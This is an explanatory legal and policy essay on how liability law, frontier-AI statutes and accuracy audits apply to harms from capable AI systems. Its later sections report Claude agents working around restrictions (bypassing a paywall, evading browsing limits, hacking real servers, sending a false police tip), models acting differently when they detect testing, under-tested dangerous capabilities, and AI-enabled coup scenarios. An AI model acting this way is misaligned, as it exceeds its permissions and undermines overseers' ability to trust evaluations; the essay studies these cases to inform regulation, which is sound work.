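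The private facts claim has a serious weakness against chatbots because it requires publicity, which generally means telling the public or a large number of people. A chatbot that names the woman in the photograph tells only one user, though that is enough to put her in danger if the user is stalking her. The First Amendment limits the claim further. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned an award against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name, because the newspaper had lawfully obtained the name from a police report.

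### Prices set from personal data

Companies can also use true information about people to decide how much to charge them. Since 2022, EU law has required traders to tell consumers when they have personalized a price through automated decision-making. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires a notice that "this price was set by an algorithm using your personal data," but neither law limits the price itself.

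Suppose three guests would pay at most $100, $150 and $200 for a hotel room that costs the hotel $60 to provide. If the hotel has to charge everyone the same, its best price is $150. Two guests book, the hotel makes $180, and the third guest pays $50 less than their maximum. If software correctly estimates each guest's maximum, the hotel charges $100, $150 and $200 and makes $270. The first guest now gets a room, but everyone pays their maximum. The third guest's extra $50 is a competence harm, since the hotel could charge it only because the estimate was right.

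That guest would learn from a notice that her data affected the price, but not that someone else paid half as much. Disclosure did little to protect buyers in the bookshop experiment and may do little here. The AI Act's bans could go further in extreme cases. The European Commission suggests that "exploitative and unfair differential pricing" could count as disproportionate treatment under the social scoring ban. It also calls it manipulation to secretly read shoppers' emotions so as to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

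### Why "defect" is an obstacle

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. A product that works as designed can still be defective if the design is unsafe. But the injured person has to show what is wrong with the design, which is difficult when the danger comes from a feature customers wanted, such as the sharpness of a kitchen knife.

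The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider how a system's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

The directive still gives more help to victims of malfunctions. If a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, a court presumes that it was defective. Someone hurt by a system that works doesn't get that presumption, though another may apply, for instance if the company broke a mandatory safety rule. The directive compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It wouldn't help Erik recover the money he gave to the fundraising chatbot, or compensate a marcher for lost anonymity.

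American courts mainly use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a court compares the design's dangers with its benefits and usually asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

The risk-utility test works well when a company can remove the dangerous feature and keep the useful one. A video app can stop playing the next clip automatically and still show videos. But intruders and engineers both use a model's ability to find software flaws, so removing it would make the model useless to both. The victim of an attack would do better to argue that the company should have checked who was using the model.

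### The trials over addictive design

A similar argument about design succeeded in Los Angeles, although not under product liability. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that she said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded $6 million over designs that kept users hooked, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes that a verdict in the New Mexico attorney general's case against Meta had come the day before.

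In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). By mid-July Meta and Google had both appealed.

The harm in the Los Angeles case came largely from how well the platforms worked. The better a platform predicts what a child will watch next, the harder it is for her to stop. The plaintiff's lawyers didn't have to prove a product defect, because the court had ruled in 2023 that the platforms weren't products for this purpose but had allowed negligence claims. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and a company can be careless in building a system that works well.

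The award is tiny for companies of this size, but the case was a bellwether, or test case, for many similar claims. If 1,000 people won the same amount, the total would be $6 billion.

The companies raise the serious objection that design and content are hard to separate. An endless feed hooks users only if they want to watch the videos in it, so a claim about the feed is partly a claim about the videos. The First Amendment protects much of that content, and Section 230, a federal law, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Section 230 is probably a weaker defense for a chatbot, whose words come from the company's own model. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed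 to settle.

### Liability without a defect

For some activities, the law imposes liability for harm even when nothing was defective and no one was careless. A company that demolishes a building with explosives generally has to pay for a neighbor's cracked wall, however careful it was. American courts usually limit this strict liability to activities that are not in common use and that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

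The table compares how the rules would apply in two cases where the AI works as intended. In the first, a video app keeps a teenager awake until she becomes ill. In the second, a model finds a real software flaw, and an intruder uses it to shut down a hospital, killing a patient. The entries are likely outcomes, not settled law.

| Rule | The video app | The flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Possible, if a doctor recognizes the illness | Difficult, unless the model lacked expected safeguards |
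| US consumer expectations test | Possible, if the danger surprised ordinary users | Weak, since users expect it to find flaws |
| US risk-utility test | Fairly strong, since the app works without autoplay | Depends on whether better checks would have stopped the intruder |
| Negligence | Fairly strong after Los Angeles | Depends on whether the company should have foreseen the attack |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Very unlikely | Untested |

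The best-known proposal to extend strict liability to advanced AI is law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil argues that courts or legislators should treat training and deploying the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, because even careful developers can't yet make them reliably safe. A victim would have to show that the system caused the injury, but not which design choice was wrong. This rule suits cases of misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal that nobody wanted it to have.

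Ordinary damages give a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $100 million, which leaves a gap of $900 million. Weil would cover the gap by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. If such an accident has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the court would add $9 billion to the award, so that the expected punitive damages equal $900 million. He also suggests compulsory insurance.

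The punitive damages are the most legally doubtful part. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $10 million of harm, Weil's award would be 900 times that. Compulsory insurance could have some of the same effect without this problem, but insurers would have to price disasters that have never happened.

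Strict liability could also discourage useful systems. Suppose a model provides $10 billion of benefits, of which its developer earns $1 billion, and causes $2 billion of harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and withdraw the model, although society was $8 billion better off with it. Supporters can reply that the people harmed never agreed to subsidize everyone else, and that a government could pay developers for the wider benefits. The objection is weaker for a model with a real chance of causing a catastrophe, because the expected harm may exceed the benefits.

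It is also unclear who should pay when a criminal misuses a model. The criminal is more to blame than the developer, but often can't be found or has no money. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't monitor its users or withdraw it later, so strict liability might end open releases of powerful models. Some people would welcome that, but it would also keep those models from researchers and small companies.

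A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 took a narrower approach. It would have made developers strictly liable to people other than the user when a model did something that would be negligent or otherwise wrongful if a person did it. This liability would have applied only if the user neither intended nor could have anticipated what the model did. The bill could cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's network to finish an ordinary task, but not a break-in that the user asked for.

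Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove a defect but must still show an injury the law recognizes. Under Weil's proposal, the hospital patient's family could therefore sue, but someone who stays home from a march because a camera might correctly identify her could not.

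## What do laws on dangerous AI capabilities cover?

Liability law usually applies after someone has been hurt. Newer laws place duties on the developers of the most capable models before any harm occurs, and those duties depend on what a model can do, whether or not its outputs are right. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and the EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models with "systemic risk."

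### Which models the laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any for later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

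A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments of text would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations to train. The European rules would cover this model, but the Californian and New York ones would not.

Computing power is only a rough measure of a model's abilities, since a better training method can make a smaller model just as dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may eventually need a separate law. The European Commission has more discretion because it can designate a model below the threshold based on its test results, number of users and other criteria.

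### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
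- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's definition is the same, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, better known as SB 315, has the same casualty and damage figures. None of these definitions requires the model to make a mistake, and a model that gives accurate advice on nerve gas is more of a catastrophic risk than one that gives inaccurate advice.

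The human oversight wording narrows the second item considerably. A criminal who directs a model through a cyberattack step by step is arguably supervising it, so the definition may not cover the attack even if it shuts down a dozen hospitals.

California and New York also exclude information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion applies when a model repeats a textbook but not when it discovers something new, so it will matter less as models get better at research.

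### What developers have to do

A large developer in California must publish a safety framework and follow it. The company sets its own thresholds for deciding which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the framework describes those thresholds, how the company tests for such capabilities and what it does when it finds them. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

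SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control that injures someone. It also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not whether the model is safe. Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

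| Law | Start | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, systemic-risk chapter | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | External evaluation under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

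Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, single out New York's 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked departure from California's law. In Illinois, reports go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). California and New York require a developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

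### Europe's wider idea of risk

The EU defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole." The risk must also be able to spread at scale, but the definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Providers must test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, then assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that SB 53 doesn't give to anyone.

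The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

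Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to strategically distort what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do. Because the code lists persuasion separately from deception, a model that says only true things could fall under this definition. The American state laws have nothing comparable. A company whose model outargues champion debaters, as in the experiments described earlier, would have good reason to look into the risk of manipulation. But the code lets each company set its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so finding that a model is very persuasive doesn't automatically keep it off the market.

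### When a better score brings more duties

A provider that raises its résumé screener's accuracy from 90 to 99 percent can report the new figure in the instructions for use and cite it as evidence that the system meets Article 15 of the AI Act. But if a frontier model's success rate at breaking into test networks rises from 10 to 90 percent, the developer may have to restrict who can use the model, guard it more closely or delay its release.

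The two kinds of rule therefore give companies opposite incentives. The seller of the résumé screener wants an easy test, while the developer of the frontier model might prefer a test that its model fails. The developer can get that result without cheating very obviously, by running only a few attempts. If the model succeeds in 20 percent of attempts at a dangerous task, a developer that tries once has an 80 percent chance of seeing it fail. If it tries 12 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.8^12, or about 7 percent. SB 53 doesn't fix the number of attempts. The European code is stricter and calls for companies to draw out a model's abilities about as well as a determined misuser could.

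A high score doesn't prove harm either, because defenders need the same abilities as intruders. The risk depends heavily on safeguards, such as refusals and identity checks. Evaluators therefore often test models with the safeguards off to measure the ability, then with them on to see how much of it an ordinary user can reach.

### Mathematics that is dangerous because it is right

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is encryption that relies on how hard it is to find particular points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers uses it. An unreleased model had found the results, and proof-checking software had confirmed them. One paper describes a theoretical attack on lattice encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers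 said the attack isn't practical. The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems (The Record, *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026).

The more worrying findings are unpublished. In a joint statement on December 5, posted by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. These weaknesses are not new, since they lie in the mathematics itself. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government systems, called for encryption upgrades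 to speed up immediately. Caputo and colleagues report that eight technology companies backed the call, and that officials said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat."

Under the zero-error test, any harm from these discoveries would be a competence harm, because a flawed proof would be no use to a thief. Machine checking, which usually makes AI safer to rely on, would here assure the thief that the method works. There is also no protected group to compare with another, since bad encryption exposes everyone who uses it.

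The capability laws don't clearly cover this case. Breaking an encryption system could easily cause more than $1 billion of damage, but discovering the weakness isn't a listed weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from human control. If criminals used the discovery to rob banks, California's definition might still not apply, because humans would be directing the attack. It would apply more clearly if a model carried out the robbery on its own.

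Even on a generous reading of the definition, few of SB 53's duties would have applied:

- The companies hadn't released the models, so they didn't yet owe the public a report on them.
- Nobody had been hurt, so there was no critical safety incident to report.
- The companies did have to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. Those summaries are confidential.

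New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect. In Europe, the code describes the danger better because its definition of cyber offence includes automated discovery of vulnerabilities, even when people carry out the attack. But the AI Act's chapter mainly concerns models that companies place on the EU market, so a model kept inside an American laboratory probably isn't covered until the company prepares to release it.

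The warnings caused one measurable loss, a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. SB 53 doesn't count a fall in the value of equity as property damage. Bitcoin isn't equity, so a lawyer could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply, but the claim would still fail because the model did none of the three listed things.

### A pause without a statute

Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI did was therefore voluntary under these laws. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and promised more safeguards against models helping to develop new attacks. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027.

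The NSA asked for more than that, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at its request, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The joint statement announced no pause and defended testing models for these abilities, on the grounds that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to fix it.

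The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for such sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. None of the state laws gives the NSA such powers, and a White House accord that six AI companies signed in September wouldn't either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves."

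VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime," though he approves of how the government handled the encryption findings. Secrecy is useful here because a public account of the weakness would help attackers. But a company can't easily challenge an unpublished rule, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly.

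Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort was bound to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. His objection is strong against a long pause, since the weaknesses exist whether or not American companies look for them, but weaker against a short pause that gives banks and browser makers time to upgrade.

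### Two models and a simulated network

The second case is simpler, because the laws were written for models like these. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks to test whether models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest network in every completed run, without human help. The network had fairly strong security, and the institute had not deliberately added a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

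The result is a limited guide to real attacks because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

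California's SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its own framework and to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber ability, and AISI considers its own result consistent with that rating. Although OpenAI assigned the rating itself, California can fine a company that doesn't take the precautions it has promised for models at that level. In the EU, providers of models like these must carry out adversarial testing and reduce the risks they find.

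The institute's test was voluntary. British law doesn't require developers to hand over their models, and SB 53 requires a company only to disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The break-in wasn't a reportable incident, because the network was a simulation and nobody was harmed. That seems right, since a law that treated each alarming test result as an accident would give companies another reason not to test.

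### Harms that fall between the two families

Suppose employers assess 2 million people with the software that estimates the lowest salary each applicant would accept. If each person earns $1,000 a year less as a result, the losses total $2 billion a year, twice the damage threshold in SB 53. But there is no single incident, and the software has not attacked anyone or escaped anyone's control. The laws on bias and error also offer little help if the losses fall evenly across protected groups.

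Lowering the threshold from $1 billion to $1 million wouldn't help these workers, because it applies to a "single incident" and each salary offer is a separate incident that costs one worker $1,000. The same wording excludes a chatbot that, without lying, persuades a million people to give 20 euros each that they later miss. It is hard to put any figure on the loss when people stay home from a march because a camera can identify them, or stop posting because a model can recognize their writing.

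European law leaves a smaller gap. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and the code requires companies to consider risks to privacy and democratic processes in addition to the four risks they must always assess. This could cover a frontier model that unmasks anonymous writers on a large scale. It wouldn't cover the police camera, and probably not the salary software, since neither needs a general-purpose model trained with anywhere near 10^25 operations. The systemic-risk duties also fall on the model's developer, but the employer chooses to make low offers.

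### Do these laws rely too much on disclosure?

SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A stronger bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 and then dropped it from the final RAISE Act.

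The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them. Akerman also says that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois's auditors will check this, but only against what the company promised. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass and specific promises add legal risk.

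The fines are unlikely to change this. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.002 percent for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the second company would be $1.5 billion.

Disclosure still does some good. A company that has published a framework can't easily claim that nobody foresaw the danger, and an injured person could use the document in a negligence case. Employees who see their company ignoring the framework can report a specific failure. But people can only act on what they can see, and California lets companies redact information for cybersecurity and national security. The public might have learned almost nothing from a properly redacted report on the unpublished weaknesses in encryption.

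### Do they distract from present harm?

In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticized an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, arguing that a focus on hypothetical risks ignores the harm AI systems already do, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. The statement predates the laws on dangerous capabilities, but its objection applies to them too. SB 53, for example, does nothing for someone jailed because of a false face match.

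The word "hypothetical" suits these risks less well after the cryptography and cyber cases, although nobody is known to have been hurt in either.

Some evidence also counts against the claim that one concern displaces the other. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI catastrophes. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and critics worry mainly about legislators' attention.

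Legislators have passed both kinds of law. California enacted SB 53 and its rules on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other, and Illinois has a law on discriminatory hiring tools as well as SB 315. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new AI office, so the office shouldn't take money away from enforcing discrimination law.

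## Could rules built on accuracy govern AI that is dangerous because it is capable?

Laws on dangerous capabilities cover a handful of developers, while rules on accuracy and bias already apply to many ordinary employers and landlords. Lawmakers might therefore hope to extend the familiar rules to more powerful systems. The argument that this can't work has four steps:

1. Rules on accuracy and bias push companies to build systems that are right more often, and equally often for every group.
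2. Some dangers grow as a system is right more often.
3. A company can therefore comply better every year while its systems become more dangerous.
4. So rules on accuracy and bias cannot control those dangers on their own.

Raji and colleagues, who documented how often AI products fail, would dispute step 2 for the many tools that have never worked well. Anyone who regards misalignment as a kind of error would dispute it for misaligned systems, since to them a system that gets better at something nobody wanted isn't right more often. Other critics accept all four steps but don't think they matter much. Some would keep the audits and reports that accuracy rules have produced but use them to measure danger, while others would pass separate laws for capable models.

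Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies adapt their products to whatever categories a law contains, so compliance can rise while harm moves somewhere less visible. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. Step 3 is a narrower claim and doesn't depend on Paz's, because a company's systems can become more dangerous even if it complies in good faith.

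### Competence at the wrong goal

Stephen Hawking said in 2015 that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they can't easily stop should be sure it is the purpose they really want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed Wiener's point in the 2010s, arguing that a system that optimizes some quantities will often push the ones nobody mentioned to extreme values. For example, software told only to shorten delivery times might send every truck past a hospital at night, and better software would find more shortcuts of this kind.

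Skeptics have good replies. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. They said that evolution gave some animals this desire, but that engineers have no reason to build it into AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has questioned whether a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity yet lack the common sense to see that people didn't want what it was doing.

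Today's language models partly support Mitchell's view. If a company asked one how to reduce its open complaints, the model would probably understand that the company didn't want a longer complaint form. But a model can understand what people want and still do something else.

### What would an audit have recorded?

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four categories and describes their real-world impact as minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most were forms of what the company calls "persistence," in which Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

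One case involved vote counts in Georgia, which the state publishes on a dashboard for a fee. Anthropic staff were using Claude to collect public data for a statistics project. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) reports that Claude, unprompted, requested an access token through an old version of the state agency's website and retrieved the counts without paying. It didn't open any individual voter's records.

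In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a tip claiming to recall "someone matching the description," although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam.

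The table shows what different checks would probably have recorded. The entries are inferences from what Anthropic disclosed.

| What Claude did | Accuracy audit | Bias audit | Check on whether it stayed within its permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw | Success, if the commands worked | Nothing | Violation |
| Sent the police a false tip | Success if the task was to complete a form, failure if the content had to be true | Nothing | Unclear, because the instructions had a gap |
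| Got data without the required token or fee | Success, if the numbers were right | Nothing | Violation |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool | Success, if the page loaded | Nothing | Violation |

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups, but Claude was not selecting or rejecting anyone here. The harm from the false tip came partly from error, since a model that wrote only true statements wouldn't have sent it. The Georgia case is different because the project needed correct vote counts.

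An accuracy score can be higher for a model that behaves worse. Suppose a test has 100 web tasks, ten of which a model can complete only by getting around a restriction. A model that stops at every restriction completes 90 tasks, and one that always gets around them completes all 100. A buyer who compares success rates will prefer the second model. If an auditor instead counts stopping as the correct result on those ten tasks, the first model scores 100 and the second scores 90.

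### Is misalignment a kind of error?

A test that counts a workaround as a wrong answer treats misalignment as an error, measured against what people wanted. Developers already run tests like this. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that a safety evaluation measures a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, not its capabilities, and is essentially used to answer the question "did the model do the right thing?" A regulator used to accuracy scores would find such a test familiar because it still has right and wrong answers.

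If misalignment counts as a malfunction, victims and regulators can also use existing EU rules without waiting for further legislation. The EU's new product liability rules give more help to people hurt by an obvious malfunction, and its serious-incident rule clearly covers malfunctions. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, already uses the word "malfunction" for earlier cases in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. It attributes the malfunction to test environments that people had set up incorrectly.

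It is less clear that the model itself made an error in those cases. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) objected to describing AI agents as "rogue," because in the Anthropic case they were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." Anthropic later partly agreed, calling the actions misaligned but adding that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given." Even so, when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. This is close to what Russell described, since the model pursued an assigned task too far and needed no strange goal of its own to do so.

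Whether the model erred depends on whose wishes the auditor judges it by. Claude did what the exercise asked, but not what Anthropic would have wanted if it had known the targets were real, and certainly not what the owners of the servers wanted. An auditor can check a tumor detector against biopsy results, but an agent can do things that nobody has considered, so someone first has to notice an action and then decide whether it was wrong.

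Measuring error against the operator's wishes also misses the harm done by an obedient system. Suppose a mayor asks an AI agent to search the tax records of everyone who spoke against her at a public meeting. The agent finds real irregularities, reports them truthfully and does only what she asked. By her standard it made no errors, and that same standard would count a refusal as an error, even though many people would want the agent to refuse.

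Reliable obedience can also concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs the system. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without many other people's cooperation. Suppose an illegal order requires 1,000 officials, each with an independent 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all obey is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one model do the work instead, and they all respond the same way with a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all obey is 99 percent. Real officials influence one another, so the true gap is probably smaller. But a developer that measured alignment only by obedience would regard the model's remaining 1 percent chance of refusing as a defect to fix.

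A regulator could instead define an error as anything a system does that someone affected by it doesn't want. That would protect the mayor's critics, but it would also protect a burglar who didn't want a camera to recognize him. Someone has to decide whose wishes should count, and better measurement can't settle that.

### Can audits and impact assessments be reused?

The procedures developed around accuracy could still help even if accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A company that already assesses the effects of its products, hires auditors and reports incidents could apply the same procedures to dangerous abilities, and the laws on frontier models already require versions of them.

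Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, calls this approach risk regulation. In *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), she explains that it appeals to lawmakers because harms from AI often affect whole populations, are hard to trace to one cause and may not have happened yet, which makes lawsuits difficult. These reasons apply to dangerous capabilities at least as well as to bias.

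But risk regulation also has weaknesses that Kaminski calls "policy baggage." One of the main complaints in Kaminski's longer article, *Regulating the Risks of AI*, is that risk regulation tries to fix a technology so that people can use it, and rarely considers whether they should use it at all. An assessor who examines a biased camera can recommend better training data. If the camera correctly identifies every marcher, an assessor whose job is to find faults might find nothing to fix and approve it.

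Risk regulation also works best on harms that people can quantify. Kaminski cites another legal scholar, Daniel Farber, who observed that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it couldn't quantify the risk. The chance that a model will help someone take over a government is also hard to quantify, so an assessor who must give a number may leave that danger out.

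Kaminski is also concerned that experts can make political choices that look technical. For example, a developer's safety framework might allow the release of a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The developer's engineers may be able to estimate that chance, but they have no special authority to decide that the public should accept it. Risk regulation also usually fails to compensate people who are hurt.

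Kaminski wants lawmakers to keep risk regulation, but argues that it should include precautionary rules and liability. The EU's AI Act has bans as well as impact assessments, though it leaves much of the checking to companies.

Capable models are also harder to audit because they can often detect that they are being tested. A résumé screener gives the same score whether an auditor or an employer uses it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how AI agents handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect explanations of the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

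These results suggest that a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model might also behave better in tests than in real use, and an auditor often can't tell which is happening. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that internal evidence indicated that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for that model. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the models' behavior, or in which direction.

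Rare disasters are hard to test for even if a model behaves consistently. An agent that does something disastrous in 1 of every 10,000 tasks has an accuracy of 99.99 percent, which would look excellent in almost any other audit. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a disaster. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a single disaster. At that rate, a popular agent that carried out 10 million tasks would go disastrously wrong in about 1,000 of them.

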